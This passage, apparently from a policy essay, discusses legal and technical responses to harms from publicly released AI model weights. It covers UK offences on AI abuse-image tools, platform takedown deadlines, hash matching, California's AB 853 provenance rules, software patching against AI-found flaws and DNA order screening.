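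The UK offence depends on the purpose for which somebody made or adapted the tool, not on everything it can do. The Home Office says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A general image model that people can misuse to make abuse images therefore stays legal, even if its safeguards are poor, whereas the EU's new prohibition can cover a provider that lacks reasonable safeguards. A person accused under the UK law of possessing or supplying one of these tools has a defence if they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. That protects someone who innocently downloads a file called "Test model", but a guilty person can also claim ignorance in court.

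A hosting site isn't guilty of storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. This duty is clearer than the one in AB 853, because the file is illegal whether or not the pictures it generates carry a mark. The obvious way to check a suspicious model is to generate an illegal picture, so the Act lets the government authorise organisations to possess and test such models.

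The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The Home Office puts the increase over the previous year at 26,385%, which implies 13 videos in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found more AI abuse images than in the whole of 2025. The charity may be getting better at finding this material, but that is unlikely to explain much of the rise from 13 videos to 3,443. The figures don't show whether the new offence works, because most or all of them come from before it could apply.

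The Act also lets border officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains abuse material. Software then compares the device's contents with a police database of known images, which takes about 15 seconds. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence. But the scan can't recognise an image that isn't in the database, and a person with a fine-tuned model can make new images indefinitely. Finding the model would presumably require a full examination of the device.

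### Social networks and help for victims

Victims of AI-generated intimate images usually want other people to stop seeing the images, and a social network can remove them without knowing which model produced them. According to the British government's summary, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours and lets courts order offenders to delete them. In the US, the Take It Down Act has imposed a 48-hour deadline on platforms since May 2026.

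A picture can spread through a school within a two-day removal deadline. The deadline also gives a small site little time to judge whether a complaint is true, and the safest response to a doubtful complaint is to delete the picture. Some lawful pictures will therefore disappear. That seems acceptable for a rule covering intimate images, but it would be much less acceptable for one covering political satire.

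British platforms may soon have to look for child abuse material instead of waiting for complaints. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the British culture ministry (DCMS), refers to "new laws" under which platforms must remove offenders as soon as they share such material. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) describes the measures as proposals from Ofcom, the regulator. The measures cover AI-generated material, and fines could reach 10% of a company's global revenue.

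Platforms find known images by matching hashes. Image hashes can tolerate small changes such as resizing, so they work better than hashes for model weights. Matching still misses a newly generated image until somebody reports it and adds its hash to the list. It can limit how far an image spreads but does little to reduce how many images people make.

From January 2027, AB 853 requires large platforms to detect standard data about a picture's origin and show users which AI system made it. The law covers social networks, file-sharing sites, messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They also mustn't knowingly remove that data where keeping it is technically feasible. This should reduce the accidental loss of metadata, but it won't help with pictures that never had a mark.

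### Preparing for attacks

The best response to open models that can find flaws in software may be to fix the flaws. According to Hedlin, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. If a new closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, defenders have about that long to fix such flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them.

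Suppose the closed model finds a flaw in a program on a million computers. The program's maker issues a fix at once, and every two months the owners install it on half of the computers that still need it. After four months, 250,000 computers remain vulnerable, and after seven months about 88,000. If the owners installed the fix twice as fast, only 62,500 would remain vulnerable after four months. In this example, faster installation protects more computers than three extra months of delay, and it also protects against attackers who use closed models or no AI at all.

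This assumes that defenders get to use the closed model first and that somebody maintains the software. Many hospitals and factories have equipment that nobody updates, and volunteers who maintain free software may not have time to handle hundreds of new reports. Funding maintenance would help both and would barely burden people who use open models. The four to seven months could also shrink, since Hedlin describes the general gap between open and closed models as narrowing.

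A few months' warning helps less against biological weapons, but someone with a model's instructions still needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whichever model the customer consulted. Legitimate laboratories would wait a little longer for some orders, and an attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't check.

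### Matching the instrument to the harm

| Harm | Most useful instruments once weights are public | What they miss | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images of adults | Criminal law, 48-hour removal, pressure on apps and sites that need money | Pictures that stay private, and makers whom police can't identify | Some mistaken removals; bans on consensual or satirical images |
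| Child sexual abuse images | Offences covering images and, once in force, the tools; removal by hosts; hash matching | New pictures, and models on home computers | Very low for the offences; some loss of privacy from scanning |
| AI pictures that people take for real ones | AB 853's duties on hosts and large platforms | Pictures from software with marking turned off | Hobbyists may have to add marking or lose their pages |
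| Accidents at businesses that run an unsafe model | A ban through hosts and cloud companies | Foreign hosts and companies | High if a widely used model fails the test |
| Cyberattacks | Early access for defenders and faster software repairs | Equipment that nobody updates | Low, apart from the expense of maintenance |
| Biological weapons | Checks on DNA orders and customers | Suppliers that don't check | Delays for some laboratories |
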